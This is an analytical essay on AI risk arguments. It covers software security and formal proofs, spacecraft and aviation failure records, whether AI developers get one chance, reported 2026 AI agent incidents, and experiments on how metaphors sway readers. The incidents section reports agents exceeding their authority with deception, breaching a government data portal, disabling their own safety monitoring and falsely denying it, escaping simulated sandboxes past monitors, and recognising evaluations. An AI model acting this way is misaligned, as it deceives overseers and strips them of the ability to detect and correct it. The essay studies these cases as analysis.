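Software could be insecure because nobody can secure it, or because few people pay for the work. *Security Mindset* contains considerable evidence for the second explanation. It reports that support from an organisation's leaders was the most reliable predictor of how many security defects its software had. One of its author's clients had the same flaw every year, because the programmers kept blocking the latest attack instead of correcting the underlying mistake. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered. In November 2026 Schneier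 similarly blamed economic incentives for a series of computer failures at banks, an airline and other organisations, none of which involved an attack.

What the comparison implies for AI depends on why computer security is poor. If no one knows how to make systems secure, that is some reason to expect even careful developers to fail at alignment. If companies neglect security because doing so costs them little, the lesson is that competition and deadlines can lead developers to neglect alignment too, and laws and customers can change those pressures. The second lesson seems better supported, and AI companies are certainly in a hurry.

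#### Proofs that cover every input

The post also states that assurance "requires formal proofs, which are provably impossible". This refers to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they have written with a proof in mind.

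Suppose a program reads item number *i* from a list of *n* items. If *i* is larger than *n*, the program may reveal whatever sits next to the list in the computer's memory, a mistake that attackers have exploited for decades. If *i* is a 64-bit number, it has about 18 quintillion possible values, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. But if the program always checks that *i* is between 1 and *n* before reading, no value an attacker chooses can make it read outside the list. We can establish this for every value with one short argument, without testing each value.

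Proofs about real software are much longer, and until recently they were rare because they took experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

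The claim that nobody can make complex software secure is therefore too strong. People can now prove that widely useful code has particular security properties, and the cost of doing so is falling quickly. The claim that most software in use is insecure still holds, and the flaws found in 2026 strengthen it. Proofs cover only the properties somebody has written down, and they won't stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger over the phone.

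Coral predicted that a secure version of a novel system would take at least 50% longer to build than a careless one, or two years longer if that was less. Coral reasoned that any quick way of working carefully can become an even quicker way of working carelessly. This could still be true if proofs took little effort to produce, but the delay would matter less. If security adds 50 days to a 100-day project, and AI makes all the work ten times as fast, security then adds only 5 days. A company in a race is more likely to accept a 5-day delay than a 50-day one.

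Much less of this progress transfers to alignment. A programmer can state in one line that a program never reads outside a list. Nobody knows how to state as precisely that an AI does what its developers intend, so there is no precise claim to prove yet. Developers can use verified software to run and protect a model, but that doesn't verify the model's aims.

In *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a discussion of that part of the post, its author conceded that proofs could guarantee many or even all of the security properties people want. The author also called alignment a largely separate problem and could imagine people solving it before they secured their software. These views are hard to reconcile with treating software security as the easier problem, and they make the long record of software failures weak evidence of how hard alignment will be.

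## Failure records of spacecraft, aircraft and AI systems: one chance or many

Software stays usable despite its flaws largely because programmers can repair it after an attack. People disagree about whether the developers of advanced AI will be able to do the same. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs after launch.

Their opponents often point to aircraft to defend iterative development, in which engineers build something, see what goes wrong and improve the next version. Speaking to Stanford HAI, Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on the safety of autonomous systems, made the comparison using models of the Wright brothers' 1903 biplane and an early airliner. Only a few decades separate the two aircraft, and he credited the progress to small improvements, risk-taking and repeated testing.

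### Spacecraft that nobody can reach

Yudkowsky gives two detailed examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). One is NASA's Mars Observer, which flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded as the engine came back into use. Engineers understood the chemistry and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

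The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to help its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another message. Yudkowsky concludes that a mechanism for correcting errors cannot fix an error that destroys the mechanism.

These accounts are accurate, but remote repair has a better record than they suggest. NASA designed the Viking lander to work on Mars for 90 days, and it lasted more than six years. In 2024 engineers repaired Voyager 1 from 24 billion kilometres away by moving some of its software off a failed memory chip.

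NASA also got another chance after Mars Observer. It put copies of most of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. Then engineers sent commands to the wrong part of its memory, which led to its loss, much as had happened with Viking. Yudkowsky agrees that losing a probe ended only that mission. The comparison shows that some failures can't be repaired from a distance, but it doesn't show that a failure of advanced AI would be one of them.

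### The first attempts to reach the Moon

A commenter on Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue argued that difficult technology can work without extensive trial and error, because a spacecraft reached the Moon's surface on the second attempt and people did so on the first. The launch record contradicts the claim about spacecraft:

| Launch | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Pioneer 0 (US) | rocket exploded |
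| September 1958 | unnamed (Soviet) | rocket broke up |
| October 1958 | Pioneer 1 (US) | rose about 114,000 km and fell back |
| October 1958 | unnamed (Soviet) | rocket broke up |
| November 1958 | Pioneer 2 (US) | upper stage failed |
| December 1958 | unnamed (Soviet) | rocket failed |
| December 1958 | Pioneer 3 (US) | rose about 102,000 km and fell back |
| January 1959 | Luna 1 (Soviet) | missed the Moon by about 6,000 km |
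| March 1959 | Pioneer 4 (US) | passed about 60,000 km from the Moon |
| June 1959 | unnamed (Soviet) | rocket failed |
| September 1959 | Luna 2 (Soviet) | hit the Moon |

Luna 2 was the eleventh probe launched towards the Moon. The American probes were supposed to orbit the Moon or fly past it, so a stricter count includes only the Soviet launches, of which Luna 2 was the sixth.

The name may have misled the commenter. The Soviet Union gave Luna numbers only to probes that got away from Earth, and it did not announce the four launches in the table that failed to do so. Counting only the numbered probes therefore makes the Moon seem much easier to hit than it was.

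Later goals took many attempts too. The first six American Ranger probes failed before Ranger 7 sent back more than 4,300 photographs in July 1964. The Soviet Union failed eleven times to land a probe gently before Luna 9 succeeded in 1966.

Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, which was possible partly because NASA had rehearsed almost everything beforehand. Robotic Surveyor probes had landed safely, and two crews had orbited the Moon, one of which, Apollo 10, had flown its lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The programme had also had a fatal failure in 1967, when a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts.

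### How flying became safe

Higgins (2025), in *UND Says The AI industry Could Learn From Airlines on Safety*, puts civil aviation deaths since powered flight began at about 185,000. He describes the risk on US airlines over the previous five years as almost zero. That description is fair even though the period includes a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people, because US airlines carried some 4 billion passengers in those years.

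The improvement has been worldwide. In 2024 Jan Reig Torra and Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated a passenger's risk of death each time they boarded a commercial flight:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

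The risk fell by a factor of 39, which means that it halved about every nine years.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how the industry learned from crashes. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba and killed 35 people. Engineers guessed at the cause, made dozens of changes and let the Comets fly again in March. Sixteen days later another broke up and killed 21.

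Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights because the metal had cracked from repeated stress. The manufacturer had earlier put a section of cabin through at least 16,000 such cycles without a failure. But it had first tested the same section at much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal and made the test easier on the cabin than real flying.

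The Comet crashes killed everyone aboard, but investigators were alive to study the wreckage, and airlines could ground their aircraft. The investigators also had other Comets of the same design to test. They had no flight recorder, but David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the Comet problem, later invented one that also recorded cockpit voices. According to Gizmodo, analysts now study recorder data from every flight and can spot when landings at a particular runway are becoming riskier, before anyone crashes there.

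Investigators also need independence. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that America's National Transportation Safety Board can visit a crash site, read the flight logs and interview staff, but can't make rules. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes them. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators to politicise them.

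Even this arrangement doesn't ensure that new rules address the cause of an accident. After Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed in 2009, the FAA raised the minimum flight experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours, although both pilots of that flight already had more.

### Whether a failure leaves people able to correct it

The critical question for both comparisons is whether people can still notice a failure and correct it afterwards. This can be a matter of degree. Suppose that each attempt at something has a chance *s* of success and a chance *f* of a failure so bad that nobody can try again. Any other failure is survivable, and people keep trying until they succeed or can't continue. Then:

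chance of eventual success = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

If *s* is 10%, the result depends heavily on *f*:

| Chance of a final failure on each attempt | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

The early Moon programmes were close to the top row, since they could afford another rocket. Yudkowsky and Soares put superintelligent AI near the bottom. In reality, *s* should rise as developers learn from their mistakes, but *f* should also rise as AI systems become more powerful.

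*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes several ways learning from mistakes can break down. A sudden jump in ability or a deceptive AI could cause this, but he thinks some more mundane causes do so more reliably. For example, if an executive paid programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they would write software that fails silently. He thinks training AI on human ratings also hides problems, as in Cotra's example of the model that learns not to get caught.

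People also may not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its plans spread around the world before anyone thinks to ask whether it would work well as a bomb.

Leaded petrol is his historical example of a harm that appears too slowly for a laboratory test to reveal. He is right that the damage to the public took decades to measure, but people had an early warning. In 1924, a year after the fuel went on sale, lead poisoning killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey, and scientists warned about exhaust fumes. The United States didn't finish removing lead from fuel for road vehicles until 1996. People didn't see the whole problem, but they also failed to act on the part they saw.

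Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where iteration fails, since humanity probably survives the others anyway. One reader objected that feedback comes in degrees, and that researchers can often reformulate a problem to get more of it. The leaded petrol case suggests another objection, that even when people can see and fix a problem, somebody still has to fix it.

### The argument over one chance

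*A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the book's online supplement, explains the one-chance claim. Developers have to align an AI before it can kill everyone, and the alignment has to last once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up. Researchers could trick a weak AI into thinking it has a chance to take over, but they would then be testing an AI that is easy to trick.

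Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that cannot resist control and AI that can. They expect a long stage in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they think people will find and correct problems during that stage. They note that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

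Other reviewers have made similar objections. Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) argues that the claim depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book barely defends. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) also finds that the book doesn't explain the break it expects.

Yudkowsky replies that gradual change doesn't guarantee enough time to learn. France built the Maginot Line to stop a sudden German attack, and its generals calculated that an army would need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest. In 1940 Germany got through quickly, and France fell within weeks. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France couldn't redesign its defences between battalions. France could survive many small mistakes and still have no chance to try again after a big one.

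This is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual progress alone is enough. But neither it nor the example of aviation can show whether AI will leave people enough time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that his opponents often accept that there will be a first critical attempt. They think experiments on earlier systems will help with it, so the disagreement is over how much of what people learn will carry over.

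Another example from the supplement makes this clearer. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy Earth if it fails. Scientists know only Newton's physics, which has passed countless tests, and their one hint of trouble is a few oddities such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by these amounts:

| Speed | True momentum compared with Newton's figure |
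|---|---|
| 30 km/s (the Earth's speed around the Sun) | higher by 1 part in 200 million |
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.5% higher |
| 90% of the speed of light | 2.3 times as high |

Scientists who relied on tests at everyday speeds would get the delivery badly wrong. But the error grows smoothly with speed, so they would notice it in time if they could launch faster and faster probes first. Developers can do something similar with AI if failures at intermediate levels of ability are visible and survivable.

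#### Whether the claim can be tested

Barnett and colleagues also call the theory behind the book unfalsifiable. They say it makes no testable predictions about today's AI, and that its supporters explain away good behaviour as an act. If a theory fits both obedience and disobedience, neither is evidence for it. This complaint is fair for some of the book's reasoning but weaker against the one-chance claim, because the opposite claim, that people will still be able to correct a superintelligent AI after it fails, can't be safely tested either.

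Researchers can test some of the assumptions on each side by comparing one generation of models with the next, checking whether models behave differently when nothing suggests they are being monitored, and measuring whether overseers are getting better or worse at spotting misbehaviour. Neither essay names any results that would change its conclusion.

### What AI developers caught in 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June and that the government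 didn't hear about it until September.

In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it hadn't told the public because the incident was similar to others it had shared. An accident investigator would want to know about similar incidents too, since they can show that an earlier repair didn't work. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers later found traces of the agents on several more websites.

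OpenAI also acted on failures. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

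These events support Barnett and colleagues' account of present systems. People noticed the failures, survived them and could still stop and change the models. Some delays were long, though, and a three-month delay matters more when the systems improve every few months.

The 19 cases are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agents exceeded their authority and also used some deception. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate like the one for airline deaths without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

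AI incident databases also lack investigators like those in aviation, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of an agent's actions and information about the system and its tools, and make both available to investigators. If developers have kept the model and the logs, AI investigators would have an advantage over aviation investigators, because they can run exact copies of the agent through the same situation many times.

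Developers could also estimate how much misbehaviour their monitors miss by secretly planting cases for them to find. If the monitors caught 80 of 100 planted cases and 19 real ones, that would suggest about 24 real cases in all. But this works only if real misbehaviour is no harder to spot than the planted kind, and a model that hides its misbehaviour would make the estimate too low.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These results show what models can do when told to, but not how often they would try it on their own. Lawrence Chan,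 formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are also learning to recognise when somebody is evaluating them. Testing a Comet in a water tank could also mislead engineers, but the aircraft couldn't recognise the test and behave better because of it.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closest to Viking's fatal update. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI found out and could still correct the agents. Its published cases can't show how often agents have switched off their monitoring undetected, because OpenAI could only publish the cases it found.

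## Surveys and experiments on readers: what analogies do to judgement

Few people who hear AI compared to a space probe or an airliner look up the launch records or accident statistics, so if the comparison changes their opinion, it usually does so without that evidence. Barnett complained that audiences mistake such illustrations for arguments. Experiments on readers can partly test this complaint.

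The complaint makes two claims, that analogies persuade people and that they mislead them. Persuading people means only changing their minds, while misleading them means moving them further than the evidence justifies or in the wrong direction. A reader who raises their estimate of a danger from 5% to 15% after reading about tiger cubs has been persuaded. They have also been misled if the evidence supports 5%, but if it supports 20%, their estimate is now more accurate. Most experiments on readers measure only persuasion.

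### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor, and the vast majority chose the statistics.

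In further experiments, changing a single word in the first sentence was enough to produce a similar gap (71% and 54%). But the word made no difference when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor. The metaphor affected which aspect of the problem people chose to investigate when it appeared in the first sentence, but not when it appeared in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to organise the facts that follow. If so, opening a chapter with an allegory may influence how readers interpret the rest of it.

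These experiments had no neutral version, so they couldn't show whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced people's answers. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one, "Crime is a problem", and ran four experiments. In the largest, 1,026 participants ranked five policies, which were either reforms or enforcement. On average, their top two included 1.05 enforcement policies with the beast, 1.09 with the virus and 1.10 with the neutral version. The metaphors had no detectable effect in any of the four. In the two experiments where people also ranked the policies before reading, support for enforcement rose afterwards, whichever version they read. Part of that rise may be because the first ranking was about large cities in general and the second was about one city in trouble.

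Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked a new group to rate the policies from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), neighbourhood watch scored 37, down from 59 a few years earlier. They therefore reclassified it and combined Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. Enforcement was the first choice of 34.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor. Under the old classification, the same data had shown more support for enforcement among those who read the virus metaphor.

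The new ratings are a fair reason to reclassify the policy, but it is hard to put much trust in an effect that changes direction when one policy is reclassified. A second new experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two options, police patrols or education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In this experiment the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, while the parties differed by 22.

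*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) let people propose their own solutions, as in the first experiment, and again got different answers for the beast and the virus. Using a simile instead of a metaphor made no difference. This suggests that a writer who says AI is *like* a tiger may influence readers about as much as one who says it is a tiger.

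The effect is probably real but small, and people seem not to notice it. About a third of the participants in the later experiments couldn't remember which metaphor they had read, but it influenced them as much as it influenced the other participants. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* had reported the same pattern in 2013. Asking readers whether an analogy swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

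### Averages over many experiments

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments with a non-metaphorical version, which excluded the 2011 study of crime. Effects were measured with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread of opinion within the groups.

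If opinions follow a bell curve, one can convert a *d* of 0.11 into the chance that a random reader of the metaphorical version agrees with its message more than a random reader of the plain version does. 50% would mean no effect.

| Experiments | Number | *d* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 | 0.11 | 53% |
| Metaphorical words | 55 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 56% |
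| Those measuring beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Those measuring attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 53% |

The experiments showed no clear effect on what people intended to do. The true averages may also be a little lower, because experiments in journals had larger effects (0.13) than those in dissertations and other outlets (0.05), though that difference could be due to chance.

Experiments on words change a text's vocabulary, for example by describing a financial crisis in the language of war. Experiments on concepts build a whole text around a comparison, such as treating an election as a game, and may not use any metaphorical words. An extended analogy between AI and evolution is closer to the second kind. But a report that treats an election as a game also gives readers different information, such as who is ahead in the polls, so some of the larger effect found in experiments on concepts may come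 from that information.

The metaphors tested in experiments may also be milder than those people hear in politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and found that scholars who analyse political language typically examine more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. Average effects from experiments might therefore understate the effect of hearing AI compared to a grown tiger that will kill everyone.

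### Texts about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these read a version with human-like wording, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think". The other half read a version that referred to "mechanisms" instead. Everyone answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

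The team used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

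A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including the claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but that result is weaker because the questions about testing were different before and after. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about people losing control of AI changed.

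This experiment tested wording rather than analogies. The nuclear comparison was only one passage in a packet full of warnings, so the results can't show how much of the change it caused. The change also doesn't show that the packet misled anyone. The packet gave readers arguments and facts they may not have known, and changing one's mind in response can be reasonable. The effect on readers of the crime reports is harder to justify, since both groups had the same facts.

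To find out whether an analogy misleads people, experimenters need questions with known answers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they thought of it as flowing water or a teeming crowd. Here physics can say who is right. If a battery of voltage *V* drives a current through one resistor of resistance *R*, then:

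current through one resistor = *V* / *R*

current through two, one after the other = *V* / (2*R*)

total current through two, side by side = 2*V* / *R*

Someone who pictures electric current as a crowd passing through gates can see that a second resistor beside the first increases the current, just as a second gate lets more people through. If they instead picture each resistor as a blockage in a pipe, they may expect a second one to reduce the flow wherever it is placed, which is wrong when the two are side by side.

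Researchers could do the same with AI by asking people to predict the results of experiments they haven't heard about. For example, people who think of cheating among AI agents as a virus might expect honest teammates to protect an agent. In Vaid's experiment, however, seeing honest teammates fail made cheating more likely. If people who had read the virus comparison got this wrong more often than people who hadn't, the comparison would have misled them.

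### The supply of comparisons

In these experiments, the researchers choose the comparison. Outside the laboratory writers choose it, and they have plenty to choose from. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 catalogue by the researcher Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of describing AI under five themes. These are examples from each:

| Theme | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
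| What AI is | an alien | incomprehensibility and deception |
| How it works | autocomplete on steroids | bias and a lack of real understanding |
| How people relate to it | an animal | protection from abuse, and liability for harm |
| How people use it | the new electricity | wide use across the economy, and who benefits |
| What side effects it has | a pollutant | damage to the quality of online information |

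Of the 55, "software" and "generator of legal uncertainty" are closer to plain descriptions than analogies, and several of the others are compatible. For example, AI could spread like electricity and still be as hard to understand as an alien. But the list is long enough that a writer who offers only one comparison has chosen it over others, and readers can ask why.

Maas gives an example from copyright law. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that contain compressed copies of their pictures. Some of their opponents compared a program to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Which comparison is better depends partly on whether the program stores copies, and people can investigate that without using either one.

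Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from members of the US public and grouped them into 20 main types. The type a person used helped predict how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, since people who already distrust AI are more likely to call it a thief. Research on the subject has grown quickly, and Making Science Public (2025) describes dozens of new papers from little more than a year.

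### What researchers take from nuclear history

Many policy researchers have drawn lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports that focused on AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, then added others from their reference lists. The 43 works cover four areas: how societies first respond to a transformative technology, security and strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within a country.

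Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology made largely of software, which private companies develop and inspectors can't easily detect. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history can provide concepts and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it can widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss.

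Her selection may favour this conclusion. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't engage enough with a nuclear case, so a short paper arguing that the analogy is useless would probably not have qualified. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but it doesn't measure whether doing so improves their recommendations.

Of the three uses of analogy, widening the options requires the least similarity between the two cases. After the Second World War, governments seriously discussed handing control of nuclear technology to an international body. Even if AI is very unlike nuclear technology, this shows that states can consider giving up control of a powerful technology, though not that they would agree to it.

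Using a borrowed concept to make a prediction requires more similarity between the two cases than using it to describe a situation. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in return. One of the works Hatz reviewed adapts this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI because their rivals could sabotage the project. Anyone can use the phrase to describe a possible situation, but predicting that the threat would work requires showing that states could detect one another's projects and damage them in time.

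Hatz's claim is least convincing for warnings. Her main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs afterwards. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that a plan which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. This lesson applies only if one country is ahead in AI and its rivals fear that the plan would keep it there, whether or not AI resembles uranium. Hatz concedes that these uses benefit from "some minimal commonality", but a warning depends entirely on what the two cases have in common.

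She also counts another kind of lesson as a warning, where a policy worked for nuclear technology but probably won't work for AI. Inspectors can look for nuclear material because it is physical, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. As she says, the insight here comes from the difference between the two technologies, but that difference alone only removes a reason to expect inspection to work. Some researchers in the review think inspectors could track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and whether they could depends on the properties of those chips.

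### A reader who drew another lesson

Experiments report averages, which can hide how an individual reader responds to an analogy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* gives an unusually full account from a reader with a background in social science and national security who hadn't thought much about AI risk before.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the sweetener sucralose as one example in the book. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet foods because those foods were rich in energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and this would have been hard to predict from how selection works. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to argue that an AI could similarly end up wanting something its makers never had in mind.

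The reviewer read the sucralose example differently, arguing that if evolution had a goal, it was reproduction, not eating calories. People in rich countries now eat so much sugar that it damages their health and fertility, so sucralose is "like a patch" that brings them closer to that goal. People also don't want unlimited amounts of sucralose, and nobody forgoes having children to eat it. The reviewer knew that this wasn't the intended lesson, but complained that analogies "don't tell me where to stop".

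This reading counts against using the sucralose example to show that unexpected desires produced by training will be disastrous or boundless. It doesn't refute the claim that training can produce such desires, since sucralose was a surprise whether or not it helps people reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares could have prevented the confusion by saying which conclusion the example was supposed to support.

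The book changed the reviewer's mind, from regarding extinction by AI as far-fetched to being "really just not sure". The reviewer credits this partly to the argument that nobody knows how close AI is to a dangerous threshold, and partly to the authors' evident sincerity in proposing something that would cost technology companies money. The reviewer finds many of the analogies distracting and prefers the passages with facts about real language models, but also asks for an analogy to explain why an AI would identify with its parameters and try to preserve them. The review contains several analogies of its own. In one, the reviewer could kill the mosquitoes in their garden but doesn't, because the spray would also kill butterflies and fireflies. The reviewer suggests that a superintelligent AI with several goals might face similar trade-offs.

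The reviewer, who knew a good deal about international cooperation, noticed that the book repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons and calls for a global treaty but never mentions the Baruch Plan, a failed attempt at something very similar. A reader without that background would have had no reason to suspect the omission. Still, a single reader who chose to write a review can't show how most people respond.
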